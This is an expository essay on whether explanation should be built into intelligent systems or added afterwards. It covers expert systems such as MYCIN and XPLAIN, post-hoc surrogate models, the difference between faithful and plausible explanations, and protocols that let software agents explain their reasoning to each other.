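# Should explanation be built into intelligent systems or added afterwards?

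## What it means to build explanation in or to add it afterwards

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of AI research that studies how a program can explain its outputs, such as why it refused a loan or flagged an X-ray. The practice predates the term. In the 1970s programmers began to write expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules supplied by human specialists, and some of these programs could list the rules behind a conclusion on request. Neural networks, which have since overtaken expert systems in most uses, compute with large tables of numbers set by a training procedure, and nobody can simply read a reason off those tables. Yet the people who use these programs still have to answer for the results. *Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Schumacher and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a doctor who must defend a computer-aided diagnosis and a bank employee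 who must tell a customer why a loan was refused.

Researchers disagree about where a system's explanations should come from. Some want designers to provide for them from the start. Others think they can be added once the system is finished, or that careful testing does more good than any explanation. Part of the disagreement is real, and part arises because authors use the same words differently, so this section defines the terms with a small invented example.

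### One loan, two programs

A bank decides on loans with a list of three rules:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed 40 percent of yearly income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, grant the loan.

An applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $20,000 and has missed no payments. The missed-payment rule does not apply to her, but the debt rule does, so the program refuses the loan. A record of the rules a program applied, in order, is a *rule trace*. Hers is very short, and anyone who can work out a percentage can check it, but it does not show why the bank chose 40 percent. A *justification* would explain why the rule is reasonable, whereas the trace only records that the program applied it. The justification might be that the bank lost money on most loans above 40 percent, but the three lines do not include any such reason.

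Now suppose the bank replaces the list with a neural network. The network multiplies sixty numbers from the same application by learned weights, adds up the products, repeats this through several more layers and outputs a score of 0.81. Any score above 0.5 means refusal. Printing every weight would not help the applicant, so the bank fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it in its place. The bank collects the network's answers on 10,000 old applications and searches for a short rule list that gives the same answers as often as possible. If it finds the same three rules as above, and they agree with the network on 9,500 of the applications, the bank can send the applicant the same letter it would have sent using the original list, saying that her debts exceed 40 percent of her income.

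In the network's case, the letter is a *post-hoc explanation*, because the bank derived it from a finished system that nobody had designed to be readable.

### Explaining and interpreting

From here on, *explanation* means an account, given by an explainer, of why a system produced an output. *Interpretation* means the receiver's own act of making sense of a system or of an explanation. By these definitions, the bank has given an explanation once it has posted the letter, whether or not the applicant knows what counts as "debts".

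Omicini (2020), in *Not just for humans*, argues for keeping the two acts separate because an explanation neither requires nor guarantees understanding. A textbook writer, for example, explains things to readers he will never meet. Omicini borrows a model from the theory of mathematics teaching, in which explaining means expressing the same matter in different signs, as when a teacher replaces an equation with its graph.

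Ciatto and colleagues formalize the distinction. For a receiver *A*, let *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X*) be a number between 0 and 1 for how easily *A* can make sense of an object *X*. Explaining turns *X* into another object *X′*, ideally one for which *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X′*) > *I*<sub>A</sub>(*X*). Nobody can measure these values directly, so only their ordering matters, and it depends on the receiver. The applicant finds a rule list easier to understand than a table of weights, while an engineer at the bank might find a plot of the network's scores easier than either. Ciatto and colleagues also require fidelity, which means that *X′* must perform almost as *X* does on the cases in question, with a difference below some small threshold δ. This rules out explanations that are clear but irrelevant.

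Many authors don't follow this usage and treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Readers of the original papers therefore have to check each time whether the term refers to building explanation in or adding it afterwards.

### Symbols and learned numbers

*Symbolic methods* compute with explicit statements such as rules, logical formulas and plans. *Sub-symbolic methods*, chiefly neural networks, compute with learned numbers that have no individually assigned meaning. Because numbers are also symbols, the distinction needs precise criteria. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, adopt three criteria for a symbolic representation: it has a set of symbols, a grammar for combining them in possibly infinite ways, and a meaning for each symbol and each permitted combination.

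The debt rule meets the requirements for both grammar and meaning. The bank could add a clause about guarantors without changing the rest, and "debts" and "yearly income" both mean something. The network fails on grammar because its designers fixed the size of every array in advance. It also fails on meaning because a weight of 0.37 in the third layer represents almost nothing without the weights around it.

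The same survey offers a shorter definition, on which a symbolic language is any language that both people and computers can interpret. That wording is awkward in this debate because it makes symbolic systems understandable by definition, when a list of four thousand rules would meet all three criteria and no reader could understand it. Symbolic rules also don't have to be written by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a list of three rules for predicting arrests that a learning algorithm found in data from Florida.

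Several designs fall between the two kinds. A *neurosymbolic system* combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. For example, a network might read the income off a scanned payslip and pass the figure to the three rules. A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that makes a network compute its output from named concepts. The bank's network would first score "heavy debt" and "unsteady income", then compute its decision from those scores alone. Language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text, often write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. It resembles a rule trace, but it may or may not record what produced the answer.

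### How a convincing explanation can be false

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either one without the other. A full printout of the network's arithmetic would be faithful but convince nobody, while the bank's letter may convince its reader without being faithful.

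Suppose the applicant's postcode pushed her score above 0.5. In the bank's old files, people with heavy debts cluster in a few districts, so a rule about debt reproduces most of the answers the network based on postcode. Two trials would expose the difference between the rule and the network. The network would grant the loan if only her postcode changed, but would still refuse it if only her debts fell from $20,000 to $10,000. The applicant cannot run these trials. She reads a sensible reason about her debts, spends two years paying off $10,000, and is refused again when she reapplies.

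The 95 percent agreement does not help her, because fidelity measures only whether two models give the same answers, and they can do that using different factors. If debt and postcode had been perfectly correlated in the 10,000 files, the agreement could have been 100 percent and the letter would still have given the wrong cause. Rudin sees this mistake in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

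A careful loan officer might well have refused the loan because of the debts cited in the letter, but that does not make the letter a faithful account of the model's decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be objectively correct about the task and still be unfaithful because the model reached the same conclusion by different reasoning.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are equally wary of measuring how well people perform with an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it without learning anything about how the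 model works. They worry most about a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score for a faithful one.

They do, however, treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a strict test would fail every method. They prefer to ask for which tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. The bank's surrogate, for example, might be quite faithful for people who have missed payments but poor for everyone near the debt line.

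### Three senses of "built in"

*Built-in explanation* is explanation that designers provide for when they design the system. The phrase covers at least three different things.

Explanation is built in *by requirement* when a system must include some means of explaining its answers, however it computes them. If the bank's contract with its software supplier requires a reason with every refusal, the network and its surrogate together satisfy the contract. The letter is then both built in by requirement and post-hoc, because it was planned in the contract but its content comes from the surrogate, which was fitted after the network was trained.

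Explanation is built in *by structure* when a person can read the computation that produces the answer as the explanation. The three rules qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting a designer's claim that a system qualifies without checking it. Their example is attention, a mechanism that gives each word of a network's input a weight. Researchers had read those weights as explanations of the network's output until later experiments cast doubt on the practice.

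Explanation is built in *by use* when the system produces or uses explanations as part of its own task. Suppose the bank runs one network for credit and another for fraud, and each sends the other its reasons when they disagree. The credit network reports debts of $20,000. The fraud network sends back a record showing that the applicant repaid half of that last month. The credit network then recomputes, so the explanation changes the outcome even though no person sees it.

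A system can satisfy any of these without the others:

| The bank's system | By requirement | By structure | By use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, with a surrogate that the contract demands | yes | no | no |
| Three rules that the bank keeps secret | no | yes | no |
| Two networks that exchange reasons, with no duty to explain the system | no | no | yes |

COMPAS may be a real case similar to the secret rule list. Based on COMPAS's documentation, Rudin thinks the model would be readable if its owner published it.

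### When, to whom and in what form

People arguing about built-in explanation also tend to conflate three separate questions. One is whether someone provides for the explanation during design or after the system exists.

Explanations also differ in who receives them. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) contrast a house seeker whose mortgage application has failed with a developer who is debugging the program. The house seeker wants to know what to change in her finances, while the developer wants to know what to change in the code, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to the other. Developers may be the more common recipients in practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey by Bhatt and colleagues in which organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting. The recipient need not be a person,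 as in the example of the two networks at the bank.

An explanation can also take different forms. The bank could send a rule, a chart, or a statement of the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. None of these forms requires a particular kind of program behind it. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) base their case in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* on this independence. They argue that machines must explain themselves to people in symbols that people already use, but they leave open whether machines need symbols for their own reasoning. In one of their systems, a user asks why the program chose its plan over the one she expected. The system draws samples from the opaque decision model, learns from them a few conditions and costs in terms of concepts the user has supplied, and uses these to build its answer. If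 it finds no answer, it can conclude that the user's list of concepts is incomplete. The designers planned the explanation in advance and its form is symbolic, but the computation behind it stays unreadable, so neither "symbolic" nor "post-hoc" fully describes the system.

### Who holds what

The oldest position comes from the builders of expert systems. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found that programs could report what they had done but could not justify it, and Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, looked back on similar trouble with the medical program MYCIN. Omicini wants every agent to be required to explain itself and to use explanation, first of all with other agents. Kambhampati and colleagues want systems to communicate with people through symbols, however the systems work internally. Rudin wants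 models whose structure people can read wherever the stakes are high and such models perform as well as others. Defenders of post-hoc explanation answer that readable models often perform worse on images, sound and text. Weld and Bansal favour readable models for smaller problems, but think that with thousands or millions of input features, an explanation made afterwards may be the only kind available. They also object to relying on tests instead of explanations, as people who think performance matters far more would do, because a system can score perfectly on a test that measures the wrong thing.

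## What the builders of expert systems learned about explanation

The argument over built-in explanation began among people who built entirely symbolic programs. The best known was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan designed at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise physicians on infectious diseases. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the team had drawn from medical experts. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that the two designers thought users would accept the program only if it gave reasonable explanations as well as good advice. Rules seemed to solve a problem with the statistical programs of the time, which users could not easily understand because the programs did not follow an expert's steps.

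### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify the organism behind an infection, it looked up the rules with conclusions about organisms and took the conditions of each rule as new goals. It repeated this until it reached a fact that only the physician could supply, and then printed a question asking for it.

In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, question 23 is whether the patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 343, which concludes that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produces rule 395, which concludes that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. A third produces rule 543, which applies to patients with bacterial meningitis for whom there is only circumstantial evidence.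 If such a patient is receiving corticosteroids, the rule gives evidence for three possible bacteria, with a weight of 0.4 for *E. coli* and less for the other two. The physician can now see how the question about weakened defences helps to identify the bacterium, and answers no. After the consultation she can ask how MYCIN knew that the patient had not received steroids, and it cites rule 395 and question 23.

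Neither kind of answer took much extra programming. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, explains that a program of this type always holds a stack of unresolved goals, which it can use to answer "why are you asking me that?" It can use the rule trace to answer "how did you reach this conclusion?" MYCIN's explanations were therefore built in, both because its designers had required them from the start and because the rules it printed were the rules that computed the answer.

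### What users wanted to know

In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) cites Teach and Shortliffe's survey of physicians' attitudes to support the claim that users will not accept an expert system unless it can explain its decisions. Users' behaviour was harder to interpret than their stated wishes. Gilbert found that explanation is common throughout human conversation, but that computer users rarely asked for it, even in experiments where a hidden person played the computer. He suggests that users may not have asked because they expected poor answers, and programs at the time could give few good ones.

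In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis (Swartout, 1983, *XPLAIN*). They asked questions aloud, and he answered them himself and taped the sessions. Some users asked about method, such as how the program calculated a figure. Others asked what the program's own questions meant. One user, told that the patient's kidney function could be "stable" or "unstable", wondered whether abnormal but unchanging function counted as stable. Users also wanted justifications. When one asked why the dose should go down temporarily, Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The tapes show that users asked for things a rule trace could not supply, but he didn't analyze them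 formally, so they don't show how common each kind of question was.

### What the trace left out

The Advisor of 1979 could already describe its own steps in English. To explain how it had allowed for one patient's myxedema, a disease of low thyroid function, it reported adding myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removing it from the "degradable conditions", setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Most of this is bookkeeping, and none of it is a plain statement that the program is about to lower the dose. Gilbert lists similar faults in other programs. Their traces followed the layout of the knowledge base, were repetitive, gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and were not adapted to what the user already knew.

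Better editing could fix some problems with an expert system's explanations, but it could not restore knowledge that nobody had recorded. Clancey encountered this problem in 1975, soon after joining the MYCIN project, when he read the rule "If the patient is less than 7 years old, then do not prescribe Tetracycline." He understood the words but could not see why the rule was correct. Tetracycline discolours teeth that are still forming, but MYCIN did not contain that fact and did not need it to apply the rule. Clancey points out that an expert can break a rule in a difficult case because he can reason about its justification. For example, a doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth might still give tetracycline to a six-year-old whose life depended on it.

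He saw how large the gap was when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules lacked strategy as well as reasons. Rule 543 checks for meningitis before it checks whether the infection is bacterial. The rule's author chose that order, but MYCIN had no record of why. Similarly, an author could put a condition about age before one about alcoholism so that the program would not ask whether a toddler drinks. The order of the rules was arbitrary, because MYCIN tried them by number. If a student had asked why MYCIN raised alcoholism before steroids, the true answer might have been that rule 535 comes before rule 543, which would be no use to a teacher.

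One simple remedy is to store the reason for a rule as text beside it. Fennel and Johannes, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, recommend rules of the form "if, then, because", with the reasons collected in early interviews with experts. Swartout had already seen that a programmer can change the rule and forget to update the text, so that the explanation no longer matches what the program does. Somebody also has to foresee every question. Explanations generated from the code avoid the mismatch, but they can contain only what is in the code.

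### XPLAIN and the recorded derivation

Swartout observed that a program can perform correctly without the knowledge needed to justify what it does. A cook can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer of a medical expert system uses medical knowledge to decide what the code should do, but writes down only the code. With XPLAIN, Swartout tried to keep that knowledge by having a program write the expert system and record how it did so.

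The program writer draws on two separate bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains textbook facts about causes, but no advice about what to do. For example, a higher level of digitalis increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of parts other than the normal pacemaker to set the beat. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also increases automaticity. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of rhythm.

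Advice comes from the *domain principles*, which are general methods with blanks to fill in. One principle, for anticipating drug toxicity, applies wherever some *finding* in a patient causes a dangerous change that more of the *drug* would also cause. Its method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and otherwise leave the dose unchanged.

The *automatic programmer* combines the two as follows:

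1. It starts from the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It selects the principle that serves this goal and searches the domain model for findings that fit. In Swartout's simplified example it finds low potassium and high calcium.
3. It copies the method once for each finding, which gives one instruction to reduce the dose for low potassium and another to reduce it for high calcium.
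4. It works out what to do when a patient has both. It may make two reductions in a row if neither condition causes the other, since otherwise the adviser would cut the dose twice for a single cause. The effects must also add up, and each reduction must multiply the dose by a number below one, so that the dose can never become negative.
5. It continues until every goal has become an operation that the computer can carry out, such as multiplying 0.25 by 0.8 to get a dose of 0.20.

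While writing the code, the programmer saves a tree that runs from the top goal to the finished code and shows which principle and facts produced each branch. Swartout calls this the *refinement structure*. When the adviser requests a potassium level and the physician types "why?", the explanation routine finds the current step in the tree and puts the matching facts into English. The physician reads that the system is anticipating toxicity. Low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may bring on fibrillation, so the system reduces the dose if potassium is low. When the physician asks why the adviser next requests a calcium level, the answer is shorter and points out the similarity to potassium. The old Advisor could reply to the calcium question only that its goal was to begin therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due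 to calcium.

The finished adviser does not consult the causal facts when it calculates a dose. XPLAIN could produce a rule trace, which describes what the code did on one occasion. It could also produce justifications, which are faithful in a different way because they describe how the code came to exist.

Recording the derivation also exposed a mistake. The old Advisor treated myxedema as a condition that, like low potassium, makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout's group rebuilt that part, myxedema failed the test that effects must be additive. They went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. It belonged in the part of the program that models excretion. The old trace had reported the faulty step accurately, but nothing in the trace showed that the step was wrong.

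Swartout considered using a second program to analyse the finished adviser and work out the reasons afterwards, which would make any program explainable whether or not its author had planned for explanation. He argued that the analyser would need much the same principles and facts as XPLAIN, and would also have to infer which of them lay behind each piece of code. It would be easier to use that knowledge to write the program in the first place. This is an early and careful argument for building explanation in, but XPLAIN was used to rebuild only major portions of one adviser, and Swartout's evidence is a comparison of its answers with the old ones, with no trial on physicians. Wick calls the explanations excellent but adds that they seem best suited to the engineer who builds the system.

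### The Explainable Expert Systems project

Swartout moved to the Information Sciences Institute in California, where the approach grew into a larger project. Its final report, by Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, traces poor explanations to three flaws in the expert systems of the day:

- Their rules mixed facts about the subject, methods of solving problems and definitions of terms, which made explanations confusing and the systems hard to change.
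- They kept no record of their design, because the step from general knowledge to specific rules took place in the builder's head.
- They produced each explanation from a template or stored text, so a user who did not understand it could not get a different one.

The project generalized XPLAIN's remedy for the mixed rules and the missing record. Builders state each kind of knowledge separately, and an automatic program writer derives the working system from this knowledge and saves the derivation. Paris illustrates this with an adviser that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. A conventional version would contain a rule to replace the command `setq` with `setf`, without the reason for it. In the project's version, the knowledge base states that `setf` is more general than `setq`, and that replacing a command with a more general one makes a program easier to maintain. The program writer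 derives the recommendation from these statements, so the adviser can give them as its reason. Paris admits that some Lisp programmers will reject the advice, and thinks the reason is critical when they do.

*A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) addressed the problem of rigid explanations with a system that planned each answer and stored the plan, including what the answer was meant to achieve and what it assumed. If the user asked a follow-up question or misunderstood, the system could use the stored plan to work out a clearer answer.

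These frameworks required a lot of work from developers. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues observe in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* that developers were slow to adopt them. Someone who wants a program that reasons well may see little point in writing down abstract knowledge and deriving rules from it when they could write the rules directly.

### Building the explanation separately

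Wick and Thompson (1989) had the same complaint about traces but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and bring in further knowledge, so explaining is a complex problem in its own right. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) adds that existing explanations suited engineers maintaining a system far better than its end users. Their *reconstructive explanation* leaves the expert system unchanged. After the system reaches a conclusion, a separate process with its own knowledge of the subject builds a path from the input data to that conclusion.

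Wick gives two further reasons. People seem to explain this way too, using textbook knowledge to fill gaps in their memory of how they solved a problem. He thinks this may be partly why human explanations are good. The separation also lets engineers choose whatever method solves the problem best. If that method is too complicated for a user, the explainer can present a simpler one that leads to the same result.

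That freedom can make an explanation unfaithful. Fennel and Johannes note that, on Wick and Thompson's view, the explanation may not reflect the system's reasoning at all. They would accept an artificial account themselves, but want it to convey at least some feeling for how the system searched. The myxedema error shows what could go wrong. If the old Advisor had a reconstructive explainer with a sound textbook, the Advisor would still lower the dose because it wrongly counts myxedema as a sensitivity. The explainer would look for a path from myxedema to a lower dose, find the one through the kidneys, and print it. The physician would read correct medicine and have no reason to suspect a fault in the program, which might give the next patient a wrong dose. The old trace, though clumsy, would have given her a chance to notice the fault.

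Swartout considered a milder departure from the truth, the "white lies" that teachers tell when they simplify an account to prepare a student for the correct one. The old Advisor made a single cut in the dose when potassium was below a threshold, while a later version reduced the dose gradually as potassium fell. He proposed that a system might describe the old method first and then explain how the new one differs. The user would end up with a true account, whereas a reconstructive explanation can leave the user with only a convenient one.

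Barzilay and colleagues also raise a practical objection. To find its path, the explainer has to repeat much of the reasoning the expert system has just done.

### The 1993 workshop

In 1993 researchers from these projects and others met at a workshop on explanation and problem solving at the main international AI conference. According to Wick's summary, they concluded that explanation is a primary task of an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem. Participants at workshops in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over this idea, but by 1993 most supported it. The conclusion reflects a change of opinion among specialists rather than the result of an experiment, and Wick himself had taken a side in the debate.

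His article includes three diagrams of how explanation and problem solving can fit together. In one, the traditional arrangement, they are nearly independent, and the system solves the problem before a separate part explains the solution to the user. In another, the system produces or uses explanations while it reasons, without changing its overall strategy. It might, for instance, simulate the effects of several possible decisions and use the results to support one of them. In the remaining diagram, explanations can change the strategy itself. A user working alongside the system might explain something about the problem that leads the system to switch to another approach.

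Explanation is built into such a system because the system uses it, an idea that researchers on software agents later extended to agents that explain themselves to each other. Wick expected reconstructive explanation to be especially valuable here. People often notice a mistake while describing their work to a colleague, and a program that tried to justify a rule it had learned might likewise find exceptions to it. The myxedema case gives this some support, although people, rather than the program, found the mistake. They found it because XPLAIN would not accept a reduction whose reasons did not fit. An explainer that accepted any plausible path would lack that check.

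Ordinary practice changed less than specialist opinion. In 1998, Barzilay and colleagues described a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and does not mention it again in the remaining 600 pages. Their design was a compromise for developers who would not reorganise their work around explanation. The expert writes the rules without thinking about explanation, and a second engineer designs a separate model of the subject in terms that people use. In their example, a program that recommends security measures for computer systems, the rules relate a defence to four other things, including its location and the kinds of damage that would cancel it. The explanation model records only that a defence prevents a kind of damage. The expert system fills in this model as it reasons, so no separate process has to find an explanatory path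 afterwards. The resulting explanation is still selective, but it draws on what the system actually derived.

In a talk to human-factors specialists, Clancey (2019) said that explanation was "an obvious design requirement" in the expert systems projects of the 1970s. MYCIN's builders used its explanations every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis, so the trace was useful to them even though it had disappointed students. Clancey contrasted this with the phone maps of 2019, which could recommend a new route but could not show afterwards how much time it had saved.

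He said that explanation is "not just a module" and has to be part of the design of the whole work system, meaning the people, their roles and the setting as well as the software. A person with seconds to act needs something different from a planner who can question the program for weeks. His example was the Boeing 737 Max 8, an airliner whose automated controls had contributed to two fatal crashes. He argued that an explanation module would not have prevented the crashes, because the methods of design, certification and training were inadequate for that kind of automation.

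## The case for explanation as a basic function of every agent

By 1993 many builders of expert systems considered explanation as important as problem solving, but they usually expected a human to receive it. Omicini starts from *multi-agent systems*, in which many of the receivers are other programs. These systems are groups of interacting *agents*, programs that pursue goals with some independence. He concludes that engineers should treat explanation as a basic function of every agent.

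### The argument

His essay comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People think in two ways. Intuitive thought is fast and mostly unconscious, while analytical thought is slow, deliberate and limited by working memory. Sub-symbolic methods roughly match intuition, and symbolic methods roughly match analysis.
2. Human knowledge accumulates only because people share it.
3. Sharing knowledge systematically, across time and distance, takes reason and representation. People developed language, writing and books for this.
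4. People share the results of intuition by making up a rational explanation and passing that on.
5. Agents of different kinds that have to cooperate face the same problem. Each is opaque to the others, so each needs a way to share how it reached a result as well as the result itself.
6. Every agent, whatever computes its answers, should therefore be able to represent its own reasoning in symbols and explain it to other agents.

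Omicini admits that the first premise's comparison with human thought is loose, but the argument depends little on it, because a neural network is hard for other programs to read whether or not it resembles intuition.

The fourth premise matters more, but it raises a problem, because an explanation made up after an intuition can be plausible without being faithful. A doctor may sense at a glance that a patient is seriously ill and then cite his colour and breathing. She may have reacted to those signs, or she may be listing what the textbook says she should have noticed. Machines that copy this human practice could have the same weakness.

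The fifth premise is an analogy, and Omicini warns that analogies easily mislead scientists, but he thinks this kind has served agent research well. The standard languages for messages between agents, for example, follow a philosopher's theory of human speech. He adds that designers of open systems, where agents of many origins meet, can't assume that agents say only what they believe, and that trust and reputation scores work poorly as these systems grow. If an agent can't rely on another's word or record, it could at least inspect the other's reasoning. Omicini offers no experiment, so the case depends on how well inspecting reasoning works in practice.

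### Explanation as a change of signs

Omicini defines explaining as a change of signs and distinguishes two kinds. A *conversion* moves from one system of signs to another, such as from algebra to a drawing. A *treatment* rewrites the expression within the same system.

A teacher who draws the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 on graph paper makes a conversion. Describing it in words, as the line that crosses the vertical axis at 1 and rises two units for every unit to the right, is another conversion. Rewriting the equation as *y* = 2(*x* + ½) is a treatment, because it stays within algebra. The new form makes it easier to see that the line crosses the horizontal axis at *x* = −½. Omicini also counts a change of coordinates as a treatment, such as rewriting the circle *x*² + *y*² = 25 in polar coordinates as *r* = 5, where *r* is each point's distance from the centre.

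Nothing is lost in these examples, because the equation and the graph describe exactly the same line. An agent that converts a neural network into rules may lose information, as the bank's surrogate model showed.

### The explanation-ready agent

An *explanation-ready agent* supplements whatever computes its answers with an explanation module, fitted to how that agent works, which represents its process and results in symbols. It also has enough knowledge of the subject to restate those symbols in different forms. Logic-based and neural agents both need these additions. Omicini suggests measuring such an agent's expressive power by how many systems of signs it can handle and how well it can switch between and within them.

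Omicini's example is a system that supports legal decisions. Some of its agents are neural networks trained on legal databases, and others reason by logic over a symbolic version of the law. Existing agent languages give them a common grammar and vocabulary, and existing techniques let each agent support its statements with arguments. Omicini also wants the agents to understand each other well enough to build a joint proposal, or a reasoned list of alternatives, before they present anything to a human decision maker.

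He gives no example, so suppose a tenant has moved out without notice and the landlord has kept her deposit. The neural agent, trained on past judgments, predicts that a court would give most of it back. The logic-based agent applies a statute that lets landlords keep a deposit to cover losses caused by a lack of notice, and concludes that the landlord may keep all of it. If the agents can exchange only conclusions, the human receives two contradictory answers.

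With explanations, the agents can make progress. The neural agent's module reports that courts usually returned most of the deposit when the landlord quickly found a new tenant. The logic-based agent has a rule that only actual losses count, but it has no information about a new tenant, so it searches the case file, finds that someone else moved in after nine days, and derives a loss of nine days' rent. The agents can now propose that the landlord return the rest of the deposit, and cite both the statute and the earlier judgments.

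### A protocol for asking and contesting

The 2020 framework of Ciatto and colleagues gives this idea a formal shape. They call an explanation *admissible* if it meets their fidelity condition. It is *clear* for an agent *A* if the new model has some representation *R′*, such as a tree or a plot, that *A* finds easier to interpret than the representation *R* of the original, by more than a threshold ε:

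*I*<sub>A</sub>(*R′*) − *I*<sub>A</sub>(*R*) > ε

Because clarity depends on *A*, Ciatto and colleagues treat mutual understanding as something agents reach through a protocol, or fixed pattern of messages, rather than something one agent can achieve alone. The receiver responds to an explanation, and the explainer can then try another representation or add detail. If the explainer has no more detail to give, it reports that the explanation has failed.

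Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations*, turned this sketch into thirteen types of message for systems that make recommendations:

| Purpose | Messages | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| Start the exchange | Query | receiver |
| Answer the query | Recommendation | explainer |
| Ask for reasons | Why, WhyNot, Unclear | receiver |
| Give reasons | Details, Comparison, Invalid | explainer |
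| Turn the recommendation down | Disapprove, Collision | receiver |
| End the exchange | Accept, Prefer, Override | receiver |

In their example, a user asks where to eat and the agent recommends an Asian restaurant. If the user sends a Why message, the agent replies that the place is close and well rated, and that the user likes sushi. If the user responds with Unclear, the agent can describe its general policy of choosing the highest-ranked match for the user's tastes within one kilometre. The user can also send a WhyNot about the local steakhouse. If the steakhouse would be acceptable, the agent sends a Comparison, perhaps pointing out that the Asian restaurant is nearer. If steak conflicts with the user's diet, the agent sends an Invalid with that reason. The user may still Override the agent, which then has to update what it knows.

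Refusals come in two types, Collision and Disapprove, because the agent should remember the first and forget the second. A vegetarian who refuses the steakhouse sends a Collision, while someone who merely doesn't want meat today sends a Disapprove.

An earlier protocol for food advice attached an explanation to every recipe. The 2023 version provides explanations only on request, because unwanted ones add to the user's mental load. It specifies when the agent should give an explanation but lets the developer choose the form. Ciatto and colleagues suggest logic as one convenient choice. The agent could answer the query `should_eat(Food, lunch)` with `Food = paella` and give the steps of the proof as its explanation.

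They also published PyXMas, a software library that implements the protocol, and left studies of its effect on users for later. A program can fill either role, but they expect the receiver to usually be a person, and the messages suit a human receiver. A diner has the right to override advice about her own lunch, whereas neither of the two legal agents has the authority to override the other.

### Two cars and a pedestrian

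The most detailed work on explanations between machines concerns *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true, what it wants, and which courses of action it has committed itself to. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, found that research on explaining such agents had mostly aimed at human receivers. They listed five things that agents would need in order to explain themselves to each other:

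- a protocol for requesting explanations
- ways to record relevant events, both automatically and on the programmer's instruction
- identifiers for the parts of the agent's state
- a way to retrieve the right records and compose an explanation from them
- a common representation that other machines can read

The common representation is the subject of a further paper. Beaumont, Yan and Collier, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, work through an example with two self-driving cars. Car A detects a pedestrian on a crossing and brakes. Car B has not detected the pedestrian and cannot account for the braking. Both cars are BDI agents, but they run on different platforms, Jason and ASTRA, which don't have all the same concepts. The exchange goes as follows:

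1. Car A's log already contains the events that led to the braking. The car perceived a pedestrian, formed the belief that one was there, created the goal `slow_down`, selected a plan, formed an intention and started to brake.
2. Car B asks for an explanation of the braking and includes in its message what kind of agent it is.
3. Car A finds the braking in its log and follows the causes back from the action to the intention, the goal and the belief.
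4. Since both cars are BDI agents, Car A translates the Jason entries into terms common to all such agents and drops the details that only another Jason agent could use.
5. Car B receives the answer and checks whether it has a plan for a pedestrian ahead. If it has one, it can brake as well.

The level of detail depends on how similar the agents are. Two ASTRA agents could exchange entries specific to that platform, while a BDI agent and a language-model agent might have to use the most general terms, which sort everything into constraints, wishes, "hows" and "whats". Beaumont and colleagues worry that meaning could be lost or distorted in translation, and they question how much very different agents can share. Their paper proposes a design but does not test it. An earlier prototype in ASTRA could record events and compose explanations from them, but lacked the protocol and the common representation,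 so the exchange between the two cars remains hypothetical.

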